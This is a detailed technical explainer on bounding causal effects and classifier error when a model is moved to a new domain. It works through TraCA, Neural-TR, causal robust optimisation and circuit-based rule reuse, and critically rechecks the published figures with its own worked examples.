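The sum has finitely many terms because the graph has no cycles. The power in each term is the number of changed weights along a path. Suppose the therapy improves lung function by 1 unit, lung function improves recovery by 1 unit, and both weights rise by 0.2. The total effect then rises from 1 to 1.44. Of the extra 0.44, the first-power term contributes 0.4 and the second-power term 0.04.

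Now write ‖M‖ for the most that a matrix M can stretch a vector, and γ for the largest value of ‖A ΔW‖ among admissible targets. The bound is:

```
‖A′ − A‖ ≤ ‖A‖ × (γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1))
```

For small γ, the bound is nearly proportional to the size of the change. Above γ = 1, the highest power dominates, so the bound grows quickly with the number of variables.

TraCA calculates two intervals. The general one uses this bound and holds for any quantity that varies smoothly with the outcome's distribution, such as its average or spread. The other, which Felekis and colleagues call directional, holds only for averages and is much narrower because it accounts only for paths that lead to the outcome. The name "directional" does not refer to the direction in which a mechanism shifts.

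### An example with two variables

Their simplest test model has a treatment X, an outcome Y and a hidden common cause, which appears as a correlation between the noise terms:

```
X := U_X
Y := 1.0 X + U_Y      U_Y averages 0.3,  Cov(U_X, U_Y) = 0.6
```

Only the outcome's mechanism may change. In the true target, the weight is 1.5 and everything else is the same as in the source. So setting X to 1 gives an average outcome of 1.3 in the source and 1.8 in the target, and setting X to 0 gives 0.3 in both.

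If η = ε = 0.2, the weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the average noise between 0.1 and 0.5. With X set to 1, the average outcome is their sum, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.7. This range does not contain the true value of 1.8, and neither did the interval for averages in the experiment, which ended at 1.72. Raising both limits to 0.5 gives a range from 0.3 to 2.3, which contains the true value.

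A user who expects the weight to rise can say so in advance. Declaring a rise of 0.5 centres the limit on 1.5 instead of 1.0. This table compares the range from direct arithmetic with the intervals that TraCA reported, keeping both limits at 0.2:

| | X set to 0 | X set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source value | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| True target value | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Direct range, no declared direction | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
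| Direct range, declared rise of 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Width of that last range | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Width of TraCA's interval for averages, declared rise | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Width of TraCA's general interval, declared rise | 6.88 | 8.70 |

With the declaration, TraCA's interval for averages contains 1.8, but with X set to 1 it is four times as wide as it needs to be. The margin allows for a change of up to 0.7 in either direction, even though the declared change is a rise of between 0.3 and 0.7. The map's correction adds about another 0.7 and the noise adds 0.2, for a total of 1.6 on each side.

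The formula for the margin also implies that a learned map can never make an interval narrower. Leaving the source results unchanged gives a map error of zero, and the other two parts of the margin do not depend on the map. A map can only improve the best guess at the centre.

Anyone with the target's records can calculate the effect in this example exactly under TraCA's assumptions that the equations are linear and the correlation between the noise terms is unchanged. Do-calculus finds no formula because it allows equations of any form. Under TraCA's assumptions, the slope of outcome on treatment in the records is the weight plus 0.6. This slope is 1.6 in the source and 2.1 in the target, so the effect is 0.5 larger in the target. TraCA used the target's records only to choose the limits.

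### Tests on simulated regions

Felekis and colleagues tested the case with no target data on two larger models. One has three variables, including a covariate like age that affects both treatment and outcome. The other has six and describes lung cancer, with smoking and genetics as causes and coughing and fatigue as symptoms. For each shift size, they drew 100 targets with shifts no larger than that size, and repeated everything on five splits of the source data. They counted an interval as uninformative if its width was more than ten times the average size of the quantity it bounds, a generous cutoff.

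In the three-variable model, both kinds of interval contained every target when the limit was 0.5 and the shifts were drawn within it. The interval for averages was 2.5 to 3.7 times narrower than the general one. When the limit was 0.2 but the shifts were still drawn within 0.5, the interval for averages contained 61% of targets for one intervention and 89% for the other, while the general interval still contained them all.

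The six-variable model was harder. At a limit of 0.2, with shifts of 0.5, the interval for averages contained only 30% of targets. At a limit of 0.5 it contained all of them, but the general interval was already uninformative. At 1.0 both were uninformative. The weight of smoking in the cancer equation is 0.9, so a user would need a limit of roughly 1.0 to allow for a region where smoking has no effect on cancer.

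The mathematics guarantees full coverage inside the limit, and these targets were drawn from inside it by design. The experiments therefore show how wide the intervals are and what happens when the limit is too small, but they provide no evidence about whether real regions fall inside a chosen limit.

Declaring the direction of the shift helped the central estimate most. In one version of the lung cancer model, Felekis and colleagues declared that both weights in the cancer equation would rise by 0.5 and drew the targets from around that value. The map cut the error by 60%, from 0.716 to 0.286, when the targets were within 0.2 of the declared shift. It did not reduce the error when they differed from it by up to 4.

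Without a declaration, the map was rarely worth using. In the three-variable model, it did worse at small shifts than using the source results unchanged, and at the largest shifts it reduced the error by only about 3.5%. Its best result was a 17% reduction in error, at the largest shifts in another version of the lung cancer model.

They also tried wrong declarations in the two-variable model. The map beat the unchanged source results only when the declared rise was within 0.2 of the true one. The interval still contained the true value when they declared −0.5, which has the wrong sign, but only because a large declared shift widens the margin whatever its sign.

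### Tree cover and oxygen in Portland's streams

The one real dataset comes from ecology. In *Transporting Causal Effects in Ecology*, Tabell, Moser and colleagues studied how tree canopy affects dissolved oxygen in streams, and found that transported estimates outperformed applying the source model directly. Felekis and colleagues reuse their 347 seasonal observations from streams in Portland, Oregon. The target is Fanno Creek, with 100 observations, and the source is the other watersheds, with 247.

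In the model, oxygen depends on canopy cover, season and a score that combines elevation, rainfall and temperature. The score also affects canopy cover. Only the distribution of the score differs between watersheds, so the limit on the weights is zero and the bound depends only on ε. The interventions set canopy cover to 45%, 50%, 55% or 60%.

The source's scores and Fanno Creek's are 1.165 source standard deviations apart, and 2 is the smallest limit tested that includes the creek. At that limit, the interval for averages contained the true value for all four interventions. Its width is proportional to the limit and reached 1.02 at a limit of 4, so at 2 it was about 0.5, three times the average size of the values it was bounding. The general interval was uninformative at limits of 0.5 and above.

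The "true" values here come from the fitted model, since nobody has planted or felled trees along Fanno Creek and measured the effect. The test therefore assumes that oxygen responds to canopy there as it does elsewhere. Fanno Creek's scores are also on record, so an ordinary transport formula gives a point estimate and no interval is needed. In a linear model like this one, the score changes only the baseline level of oxygen. Raising canopy cover from 45% to 60% adds the same amount of oxygen in every watershed, so an ecologist who wants to know the effect of more trees can use the source's estimate unchanged.

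Felekis and colleagues also tried setting the limit from the data, by picking the one at which the mapped source records best match the target's records. In the two-variable example with a declared rise, this rule gave a limit of 0.2, and the interval contained the true value. In Portland, the match got steadily worse as the limit grew, so the rule again gave 0.2, but the interval for averages missed all four true values.

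### Choosing the limit

The guarantee holds only if the true target lies within the limit, and this cannot be checked with source data. If the therapy's weight is 1.0 in the city, all city records and trials would be the same whether its weight in a rural region is 1.1 or −1.0.

TraCA reuses the solver from an earlier method, presented in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025). In that method, the limit covers uncertainty about the noise within a single system, and theoretical guarantees give a principled way to choose it. A limit on how far one place may differ from another has no such basis, because data on more patients in the city gives no information about the countryside.

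Felekis and colleagues recommend treating the limit as too small if the narrower interval misses the true effect. This works in a simulation, where the true effect is known. A hospital planner would have to know the true rural effect to notice a miss, and would then no longer need the interval.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the source model. TraCA treats that model as correct, so the margin doesn't account for sampling error, and a trial with fifty patients produces an interval as narrow as one with fifty thousand if their estimates agree. The causal graph and the linear equations must also be correct. Leaving a variable out of the changed set is equivalent to setting its limit to zero.

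A rural survey of ages and air quality would replace most of the guesswork in ε for those variables. It would give no information about η for the therapy's effect on recovery, and η usually matters more.

An analyst who has no basis for choosing a limit can instead report the limit at which the decision would change. In the two-variable example, the treatment stops helping only if its weight drops by 1.0, to zero. Clinicians can probably judge whether such a drop is plausible more easily than they can supply a value for η.

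## Three classifiers in an unseen domain

TraCA's intervals depend on a limit that an analyst cannot learn from the source data. The analyst can also do without a limit. The diagram and the source data already rule out many possible targets, and the analyst can look for the worst of those that remain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) does this to find how often a classifier, which predicts a label from a set of features, could be wrong in a domain with no data.

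### Three error rates from one set of equations

The main example has a label Y, ten direct causes C₁ to C₁₀, and two more features, W and Z. Every variable is 0 or 1. W does not affect Y, but a hidden cause H affects both. Z is an effect of Y and W.

```
causes:   C_j := U_j      (j = 1 to 10)
label:    Y := H ⊕ C_1 ⊕ C_2 ⊕ … ⊕ C_10
          W := H ⊕ U_W
          Z := Y if U_Z = 1, else W
```

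The operation ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree, so C_1 ⊕ … ⊕ C_10 is 1 when an odd number of the causes are 1. I'll call this value the parity of the causes.

| Chance of a 1 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each cause C_j | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| H | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| U_W | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| U_Z | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The changed set contains the ten causes and W. Y and Z have the same mechanisms in all three domains.

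One classifier predicts Y as the parity ⊕ W, using the causes and W. In the sources W almost always equals H, so this nearly reproduces the equation for Y. The prediction is wrong exactly when U_W is 1, which happens in 1% of cases in source 1, 2% in source 2 and 50% in the target. In the target, W therefore carries no information about H.

A classifier that uses only the direct causes predicts the parity. It is wrong when H is 1, so its error is 20% everywhere.

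The last classifier predicts that Y equals Z. It is wrong only if Z copied W (a 10% chance) and W differs from Y. H cancels out of that comparison, so W differs from Y when U_W ⊕ parity is 1. If each cause is 1 with probability p, then:

```
P(parity = 1) = (1 − (1 − 2p)^10) / 2
```

For source 1 this gives 44.6%. After accounting for U_W, W differs from Y in 44.7% of cases, and the error is a tenth of that, or 4.5%. The parity is a fair coin in source 2, and U_W is a fair coin in the target, so in both domains W and Y differ half the time and the error is 5%.

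| Features used | | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes and W | Published | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| | Exact | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Causes only | Published | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| | Exact | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | Published | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| | Exact | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

The published figures are probably estimates from small simulated samples. In slides on the paper, Jalaldoust and colleagues give 1%, 2% and 50% for the first classifier but the same 3%, 5% and 4% for the last. The differences do not change the ranking of the classifiers in any domain.

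### An effect of the label can be the better feature

The classifier with the lowest source error is the one that fails in the target. A common remedy is to predict from the label's direct causes, which gives a stable error here. The error is stable because the mechanism of Y is shared, no hidden factor links the causes to Y, and H flips the label equally often for every combination of causes. If the classifier were wrong 5% of the time for some combinations and 35% for others, its average error would change with how common each combination is, even if the relation between causes and label stayed the same.

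Z predicts Y better than Y's causes do in all three domains, although Z is an effect of Y and also depends on the unstable W. This is because Z's mechanism is the same in every domain, copying Y nine times out of ten. If the selection diagram had a marker on Z, Z could always be the opposite of Y in the target domain, and the same classifier could be wrong every time.

A simulation of Alzheimer's disease in the same paper also has this structure. Blood pressure is a direct cause of the disease, hidden factors such as diet affect both, and the mechanism that determines blood pressure differs in the target hospital. Predictors that used blood pressure fell to chance in the worst case, while a predictor that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

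An earlier paper, *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024), looks for features whose relation to the label we can compute for the target from the sources. The ten causes qualify, but Z doesn't. In source 2, Y is 1 in 98% of cases where Z is 1. In a target where every cause is 0 and W is always the opposite of H, that figure is 69%. So we can't promise a New York doctor that a positive Z means a 98% chance of disease, but we can still promise that Z is rarely wrong.

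By the same equations, Z differs from Y in one tenth of the cases where W does, so its error cannot exceed 10% in any target that fits the diagram. It reaches 10% in the target just described. No fixed rule based on the twelve features has a lower worst-case error. The worst case is 20% for the classifier that uses the causes and 100% for the one that adds W, since W could always be the opposite of H.

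### Bounding an error with no formula

Those three ceilings came from the equations, which an analyst would not normally have, but sometimes the data are enough to find a ceiling. If two cities differ only in their patients' ages, and a classifier is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones in the first city, its error in the second must lie between 5% and 15%. Finding a ceiling is harder when there are hidden common causes.

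A collection of SCMs, one for each source and one for the target, is compatible if the source models reproduce the source data and all the models share every mechanism that has no marker. Jalaldoust and colleagues call a quantity partially transportable if the source data and the diagram give an upper bound that holds for the target in every compatible collection. Park and Lee define the term more strictly for treatment effects, also requiring the resulting range to be narrower than 0 to 1. An error rate can never exceed 1, so it always meets the first definition, and the stricter one is closer to what a user wants.

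A canonical model makes it possible to search over all compatible SCMs, even though hidden causes can have any distribution and the functions can have any form. Take a feature X and a label Y that are both 0 or 1, with an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause (a diagram known as the bow). Once every noise term is fixed for a particular case, X is either 0 or 1, and Y can respond to X in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, a copy of X, or the opposite of X. Each case therefore falls into one of eight groups, however complicated the hidden causes are, and eight shares that add up to 1 describe the whole model. Balke and Pearl used this method in the 1990s to bound treatment effects in trials where some patients did not comply.

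The bow example has two sources:

```
both:       X := U_X ⊕ H
source 1:   Y := (X ⊕ H) ⊕ U_Y
source 2:   Y := (X ⊕ H) or U_Y
```

H is 1 in 95% of cases and U_Y in 5%. U_X is 1 in 20% of cases in source 1 and 90% in source 2. The target has the same mechanism for Y as source 1 and the same mechanism for X as source 2. The analyst knows this, but otherwise sees only the diagram and the data:

| | X=0, Y=0 | X=0, Y=1 | X=1, Y=0 | X=1, Y=1 |
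| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source 1 | 4.75% | 18.25% | 72.25% | 4.75% |
| Source 2 | 0.5% | 85.5% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The best classifier in both sources predicts the opposite of X. It is wrong when Y equals X, which is 9.5% of the time in source 1 and about 5.5% in source 2. (The published figures are 11% and 6%.) To find its worst error in the target, we solve:

```
maximise     the target's share of cases with Y = X
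subject to   source 1's eight shares reproduce source 1's data
             source 2's eight shares reproduce source 2's data
             Y's four response types are as common in the target as in source 1
             X = 1 is as common in the target as in source 2 (14%)
```

The objective and constraints are all linear in the shares, so a standard solver finds the exact maximum. The answer is 95.75%. This is the target that reaches it:

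| How Y responds to X | Share of cases | X in source 1 | X in the worst target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 72.25% | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 18.25% | 0 | 1 for 14 points, 0 for the other 4.25 |
| Copies X | 9.5% | half 0, half 1 | 0 |
| Opposite of X | 0% | | |

The first three columns reproduce source 1's data exactly. In the target, each response type is as common as in source 1, but the hidden cause now pairs the types with different values of X, and Y equals X in all but 4.25% of cases. The classifier predicts the opposite of X, so it is wrong in 95.75% of cases, and no possible target gives it a higher error. In source 1, 18.25% of cases have X = 0 and Y = 1, so they must be of the type "always 1" or "opposite of X". These two types therefore make up at least 18.25% of the target as well. The classifier is never wrong about "opposite of X", and is wrong about "always 1" only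 when X is 1, which happens in at most 14% of target cases. It must therefore be right in at least 4.25% of cases.

This disagrees badly with the paper, which reports a worst case of 18% and concludes that the classifier remains a good choice. The paper is right that no fixed rule has a better worst case (always predicting 1 has the same one), but a coin flip has an error of 50% in every target. The classifier's error in the target could also be as low as zero, so the sources and diagram barely constrain it.

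A classifier may still do well in the actual target. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the equations of one possible target for this example. Among cases with X = 1, the share with Y = 1 is about 34% there, compared with 6% in source 1. X directly causes Y, and Y's mechanism is the same in both domains, so the change comes entirely from the hidden common cause. Under these equations, the "opposite of X" classifier still has an error of 9.5% in the target, the same as in source 1.

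Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, for any diagram over discrete variables, the maximum over canonical models equals the maximum over all compatible SCMs, so using response types does not change the result.

### Replacing response types with neural networks

The number of response types grows extremely fast with the number of causes. A binary label with ten binary causes has 2^1024 response types. Jalaldoust and colleagues accept that canonical models are intractable in practice and offer a version that uses neural networks.

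A neural causal model has one network per variable. Each network takes the variable's direct causes and some random noise, and outputs the variable's value. Where a hidden cause affects two variables, their networks receive the same noise. There is one such model for each source and one for the target, and wherever the diagram has no marker, the source and target use the same network weights. Training then adjusts all the weights to increase:

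```
error of the classifier in the target model
  + Λ × (how well the source models fit the source data)
```

When Λ is large, the source models must fit the data closely, so training can raise the target error only by changing what the data and the diagram do not determine.

The Neural-TR algorithm reduces computation by first splitting the variables into groups whose members are linked by hidden causes. If some source shares every mechanism in a group with the target, the algorithm fits that group once to that source's data and then holds it fixed. In the three-classifier example, it can do this for Z. W and Y stay in the optimisation because W has a marker and a hidden cause links it to Y.

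Neural-TR can underestimate the worst case because gradient-based training can stop before it reaches the true maximum. Finding a compatible target with an error of 5% proves that the worst case is at least 5%, but a guarantee requires showing that no compatible target has a higher error. In ten runs on the first example, Neural-TR estimated the worst case of the classifier with W at 90%, while the exact value is 100%. For Z it found about 5%, half the exact value. Training that stopped before the maximum may also explain the 18% in the bow example, though I can't tell from the published description.

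They also tried a Bayesian method, which draws random canonical models that fit the data and takes the highest error among them. They report that its results agree with the neural ones. Like the neural method, it can underestimate the highest possible error, because 10,000 random draws may never land near the extreme case.

### Searching for the best worst case

Once there is a way to find a bad target for a given classifier, the next step is to train a classifier against such targets. The procedure is causal robust optimisation (CRO):

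1. Start with any classifier.
2. Use Neural-TR to find the compatible target where it does worst.
3. Generate data from that target and add them to a collection.
4. Retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error across the collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the new target is hardly worse than those already collected.

Step 4 is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), an existing method that people normally apply to the source datasets themselves. This protects against poor performance on mixtures of the sources. It would help little in the three-classifier example, because W is reliable in both sources and in every mixture of them. CRO instead trains on invented targets, including ones where W is misleading.

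Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that for discrete variables the procedure stops, and that with enough source data its classifier's worst-case performance comes as close as desired to the best possible. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the true worst target. It also covers only classifiers that always give the same answer for the same features, which is why the "optimal" classifier in the bow example can do worse than a coin flip.

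In the three-classifier example, CRO learned to predict Z, which is the right answer, even though the reported worst case of 5% is too low. In the bow example, it learned to predict the opposite of X.

The largest experiment used coloured handwritten digits. The label says whether a digit is five or more, with some annotation errors. Red goes with label 1 in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, and in the target the relation between label and colour can be anything. Neural-TR gave these worst-case errors:

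| Training method | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on the pooled sources | 95% |
| Group DRO on the sources | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict equally well in every source | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 25% |
| CRO | 25% |

CRO took three rounds. In the first target domain it constructed, green was almost perfectly correlated with label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on colour and its worst-case error rose to nearly 100%. The next target domain reversed the correlation, so a classifier that had to handle both could rely only on the digit.

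The comparison with the other methods is lopsided, as Jalaldoust and colleagues point out, because only CRO has the diagram. Someone who knows that colour is the unreliable feature can remove it, and the grey-image classifier does exactly as well as CRO. The three-classifier example is a better argument for the method. There, the causes and W have changed mechanisms, and dropping them leaves Z, but following the usual advice to keep the direct causes would give an error of 20%.

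### What the user has to supply

As with the transport formulas, the user needs the causal graph, but here also a changed set for every source. This is demanding but possible for a few clinical variables. It is much harder for images and text, since pixels and words are not causal variables in any obvious sense, and Jalaldoust and colleagues list this as a limitation. The coloured digits avoid the difficulty because the experimenters added the colour themselves and so know how it was generated.

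*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) is a later attempt to work with such data. It uses features from a frozen pretrained network and assumes one fixed graph, in which a hidden cause affects both the input and the label, and only the distribution of that hidden cause differs between domains. The user no longer draws a graph but has to accept this one. From these assumptions, the method builds a family of plausible targets and minimises the worst error across them.

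The bounds also assume that the source distributions are known exactly and that every combination of values has nonzero probability. Without a limit like TraCA's, a single marker can allow very extreme targets, as the bow example shows.

Even a correct worst case is mainly useful before any target data arrive. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) argues that a learner with some target data faces one fixed target, so protecting against all the others may make its predictions worse. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim add that the bound itself becomes obsolete. The source data and diagram only narrow the target to a set of possibilities, and a large enough target sample narrows it further. If the mechanism is fully shared and has no hidden causes, however, a large source sample keeps its advantage over a small target one.

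In the bow example, the switch comes early. The source data are consistent with an error anywhere from 0% to 95.75%. If the true error is 9.5%, a hundred labelled cases from the target would be enough to estimate it to within about 6 percentage points.

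## Reusing a rule when its inputs have changed

In the bow example, a small target sample soon replaced the source data. When there are no hidden causes, a few target cases can instead show which rule from the source applies in the target, and to which variables. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim work this out in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*.

### The same subtraction on different digits

Their first example has three inputs and a label, all digits from 0 to 9:

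```
source:   Y := X_1 − X_2 + U_Y   (mod 10)
target:   Y := X_3 − X_2 + U_Y   (mod 10)
```

"Mod 10" means results wrap around at 10, so 3 − 7 gives 6. The noise U_Y is 0 in 91% of cases and takes each of the other nine values in 1%. Both tasks use the same noisy subtraction, but in the target its first input is X_3 instead of X_1.

Suppose the three inputs are 7, 3 and 9. The likeliest label is 4 in the source and 6 in the target. If the digits are independent and evenly spread, a classifier that has learned the source perfectly is right in 10% of target cases, no better than guessing. Someone who knows which inputs the target label depends on can learn subtraction from the source, apply it to X_3 and X_2, and be right in 91% of target cases without any target data. Reversing the order, so that the rule is applied to X_2 and X_3, is right in only 19% of cases, mostly those where the difference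 is 0 or 5 and so equals its own negative modulo 10.

Methods that look for a stable conditional distribution find nothing useful here. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim state that no subset of the inputs gives the label the same conditional distribution in both tasks. This is slightly too strong. When the digits are independent and uniformly distributed, X_2 by itself does, but only because it carries no information about the label. The transport formulas do not help either, because they assume that both domains share one graph, which here needs arrows from all three inputs to Y. As a function of all three inputs, Y's equation differs between the tasks, so Y gets a marker and the source data become useless.

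To reuse a rule when its inputs have changed, we can separate the function from the variables it takes. The mechanism becomes a function with numbered slots, and each domain has its own list of the variables that fill them. An earlier few-shot method, presented by Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) in *Few-shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, also relied on a shared mechanism instead of similar distributions. It assumed that one data-generating mechanism holds in every domain, even where the resulting distributions look very different.

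### Learning a single rule

The procedure for one rule, Module-TR, needs data from both domains, the changed set, and the ordered list of Y's direct causes in each domain:

1. If Y is outside the changed set, rename the relevant columns of both datasets "first input" and "second input", and pool the data.
2. If Y is in the changed set, keep only the target data.
3. Estimate the distribution of Y for every combination of inputs.
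4. For a new target case, look up the distribution that belongs to the target's own inputs.

The measure of error is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. Its unit is the nat. Giving each of ten digits a probability of 10% costs ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that the excess over the best possible predictor is at most of this order:

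```
Y's rule is shared:       k^(c+1) / (ε² N)
Y's rule has changed:     k^(c+1) / (ε n)
```

Here k is the number of values a variable can take, c is the number of inputs to the rule, N and n are the numbers of source and target cases, and ε is a lower limit on the probability of any combination of values. The numerator is the number of table entries the learner has to fill, which is 1,000 for the subtraction. With 50,000 source cases and 100 target cases, a shared rule has about 50 cases per entry, and a changed rule has one case for every ten entries.

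The extra ε in the shared case accounts for differences in how common the inputs are. A pair of digits may be common in the target but rare in the source, which leaves the learner with few examples of a pair it needs. Taken literally, the bound is useless for the digit example, where ε is at most 0.00001 and 1/ε² is therefore at least ten billion. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim treat ε as a constant and concede that the ε² is not tight. The formulas are useful for identifying which of the two samples governs the error, but not for estimating how many examples are needed.

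### Composing a rule from others

Sometimes no source rule produces the label directly. In the next example, the label is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The source contains only three noisy rules, which give the larger of two numbers, the smaller, and the difference. Repeating them is enough. Each round takes a pair of numbers, applies the three rules, and passes the smaller number and the difference on to the next round. This never changes the GCD, because any number that divides both members of a pair also divides their difference. Starting from 9 and 6:

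| Round | Larger | Smaller | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

From round 3 on, the larger number is always the GCD.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call such a chain a circuit, and each value in it a position. The analyst supplies the graph of each domain and a table of which target positions share a rule with which source positions. The table does the job of the changed set, but it can also match the thirtieth position of the target with the third position of the source. Their procedure, Circuit-TR, fits each rule on the pooled data from all matching positions. It then multiplies the fitted distributions along the chain and sums over the intermediate values:

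```
P*(label | inputs) = Σ over intermediate values  Π over positions i  P*(v_i | parents of i)
```

If m of the rules in the chain have a match in the source and u do not, the excess error is at most of the order:

```
m · k^(c+1) / (ε² N)   +   u · k^(c+1) / (ε n)
```

The first term is the error in the matched rules, which shrinks with more source data. The second is the error in the unmatched rules, which only target data can reduce. Both terms are sums because every rule in the chain adds its own error. Here c is now the largest number of inputs that any rule has.

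For a chain of ten digit rules with two inputs each, 50,000 source cases and 100 target cases, the bound (ignoring ε) is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 if the source has all ten rules. If the source lacks one, the bound is 9 × 0.02 + 10 = 10.18, and the missing rule accounts for 98% of it. If the source lacks all ten, the bound is 100. Finding nine of the ten rules in the source therefore cuts the bound about tenfold, and finding the last one cuts it about another fiftyfold.

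Fitting an unmatched rule this way also requires target data that record the intermediate values, because the inputs and final label alone are not enough to fill in the table for an intermediate step.

### Choosing without the graphs

An analyst rarely knows the graphs or the table of matches, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim list every possible pattern of sharing, fit a predictor for each, and choose the predictor that does best on held-out target cases.

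In the digit example, a candidate is an ordered list of inputs for the target, along with either a list of the same length for the source or no source data at all:

| Number of inputs | Ordered lists | Using source and target data | Using target data only | Candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 | 42 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 | 42 |
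| Total | | | | 98 |

A handful of held-out cases is usually enough to tell the important candidates apart. With plenty of source data, the correct one has a log loss of 0.50 nats per case in the target, all of it due to the noise. With independent, uniformly distributed digits, the log loss is 4.15 nats for the candidate that keeps X_1 and X_2 as its inputs and 3.75 nats for the one that swaps X_3 and X_2.

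In general, the candidate with the lowest loss on n held-out target cases can have a target error that exceeds the best candidate's by up to about √(log(number of candidates) / n), so halving this excess takes four times as many target cases. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* shows when a learner can do better if the candidates are linear regression models fitted to source data on different subsets of the features. If the best candidate beats the others by a margin Δ in target error, about 1/Δ target labels are enough, up to a factor that depends on the number of candidates. With fewer labels, no method can reliably avoid an excess on the order of Δ. The general guarantee would require about 1/Δ² labels, which for a margin of 0.01 means about 10,000 instead of 100.

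Achieving the faster rate requires a more careful procedure than choosing the candidate that performs best on held-out data. The method first trains a model on target data alone and discards every candidate whose predictions differ from that model's by more than the model's sampling error could explain. If no candidates remain, it returns the target-only model, which guards against negative transfer. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, drops those that are far from the average, and repeats. The guarantee also requires a large source sample and at least as many target labels as there are features.

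In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a disease from two causes and two symptoms. The baselines of both causes and one symptom shift by t between source and target. A source model that uses all four features has a target error of 1/3 + t²/9, while one that omits the shifted symptom has an error of 1/2 for any t. At t = 3 the errors differ by 0.83, and a few labels can be enough to choose the better model. At t = 1.2 they differ by less than 0.007, so a small sample can't separate the models, but choosing the wrong one barely increases the error.

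### Subtraction against remainder

For chains of rules, the list of candidates is far longer than 98. The search, Circuit-AD, tries every way of grouping the source and target positions by shared rule with every pair of graphs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that choosing among these candidates adds an excess of at most about √(L³ log L / n), where L is the number of positions in the target chain. A longer chain has more candidates, so the learner needs more held-out cases to find the right one. Adaptation is therefore fast if the shortest chain that source rules can build is short, which by the paper's estimate means shorter than about the cube root of n.

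The GCD shows how much depends on which rules the source happens to contain. With subtraction, 9 and 1 take nine rounds to reach a difference of 0. If the source also has a rule for the remainder after division, the chain can use it in place of the difference, and 9 and 1 take a single round. This is Euclid's algorithm. The table gives the worst case over all pairs of numbers in a range, and leaves out constants and logarithms:

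| | Numbers 0 to 9 | Numbers 0 to 999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds with subtraction | 9 | 999 |
| Rounds with remainder | 4 | 14 |
| L³ with subtraction | about 20,000 | about 27 billion |
| L³ with remainder | about 1,700 | about 74,000 |
| Table entries to learn from target data alone | 1,000 | 1 billion |

For the larger range, a source with the remainder rule can save the learner almost all of the target data. Under this bound, a source with only subtraction saves nothing, even though its rules are enough to compute the GCD. A set of rules that can build any function can also save nothing, because the shortest chain may be too long to find. Finding the shortest chain for a given function is the minimum circuit size problem, a long-studied problem in complexity theory.

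The cube root comes from a loose upper bound, though. The logarithm of the paper's count of candidates grows like L² log L, not L³ log L, which would move the boundary to the square root of n. If no rule has more than two inputs, as here, the logarithm grows only like L log L. Subtraction on numbers up to 999 would then need roughly 24,000 target cases, far fewer than the billion entries in the table. Shorter chains are still easier to find, but the case for calling subtraction slow is weak.

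### Tests on random rules and on Euclid's algorithm

For the first experiments, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim generated random source and target models on digits. Each rule applied an operation such as sum, difference, maximum or minimum to at most two inputs, and returned a random digit 10% of the time. Every source had 50,000 cases, and every target started from five given digits. They compared the search with a method that is given the graphs and the matches.

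When the target chain had four intermediate steps and the data recorded all of them, the search caught up with the informed method after about 5 target cases. When the label was the only computed value, the search needed about 15. In another setting, the label came from a multiplication rule that the source lacked, and the search and the informed method both did exactly as well as a learner using target data alone. Two methods that simply pooled source and target data were 1 to 2 nats worse, so they typically gave the true label between a third and a seventh of the probability that the other methods did.

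The label-only setting is meant to test learning without observing the intermediate steps, but its chain has none. None of these experiments shows that the search can find a chain whose steps never appear in the target data.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also tested how wrong causal knowledge affects the informed method. With 100 target cases, the method had a loss of 0.74 nats when its table of matches was correct. As they corrupted more of the table, the loss rose steadily to 2.85 nats, worse than giving every digit the same probability. The search does not use the table, so its loss stayed close to 0.74 nats.

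The most convincing experiment uses a real algorithm as the target. The chain consists of five rounds of Euclid's algorithm on the digits 0 to 9, with a final step that reads off the answer. The source is a library of arithmetic rules, including larger, smaller and remainder but not the GCD. The search was level with the informed method after about 20 target cases. After 1,000 cases, the methods compared as follows:

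| Method | Loss above the informed method |
| --- | --- |
| Search without graphs | at most 0.02 nats |
| Target data only | about 0.13 nats |
| Pooled data, keeping track of the domain | about 0.22 nats |
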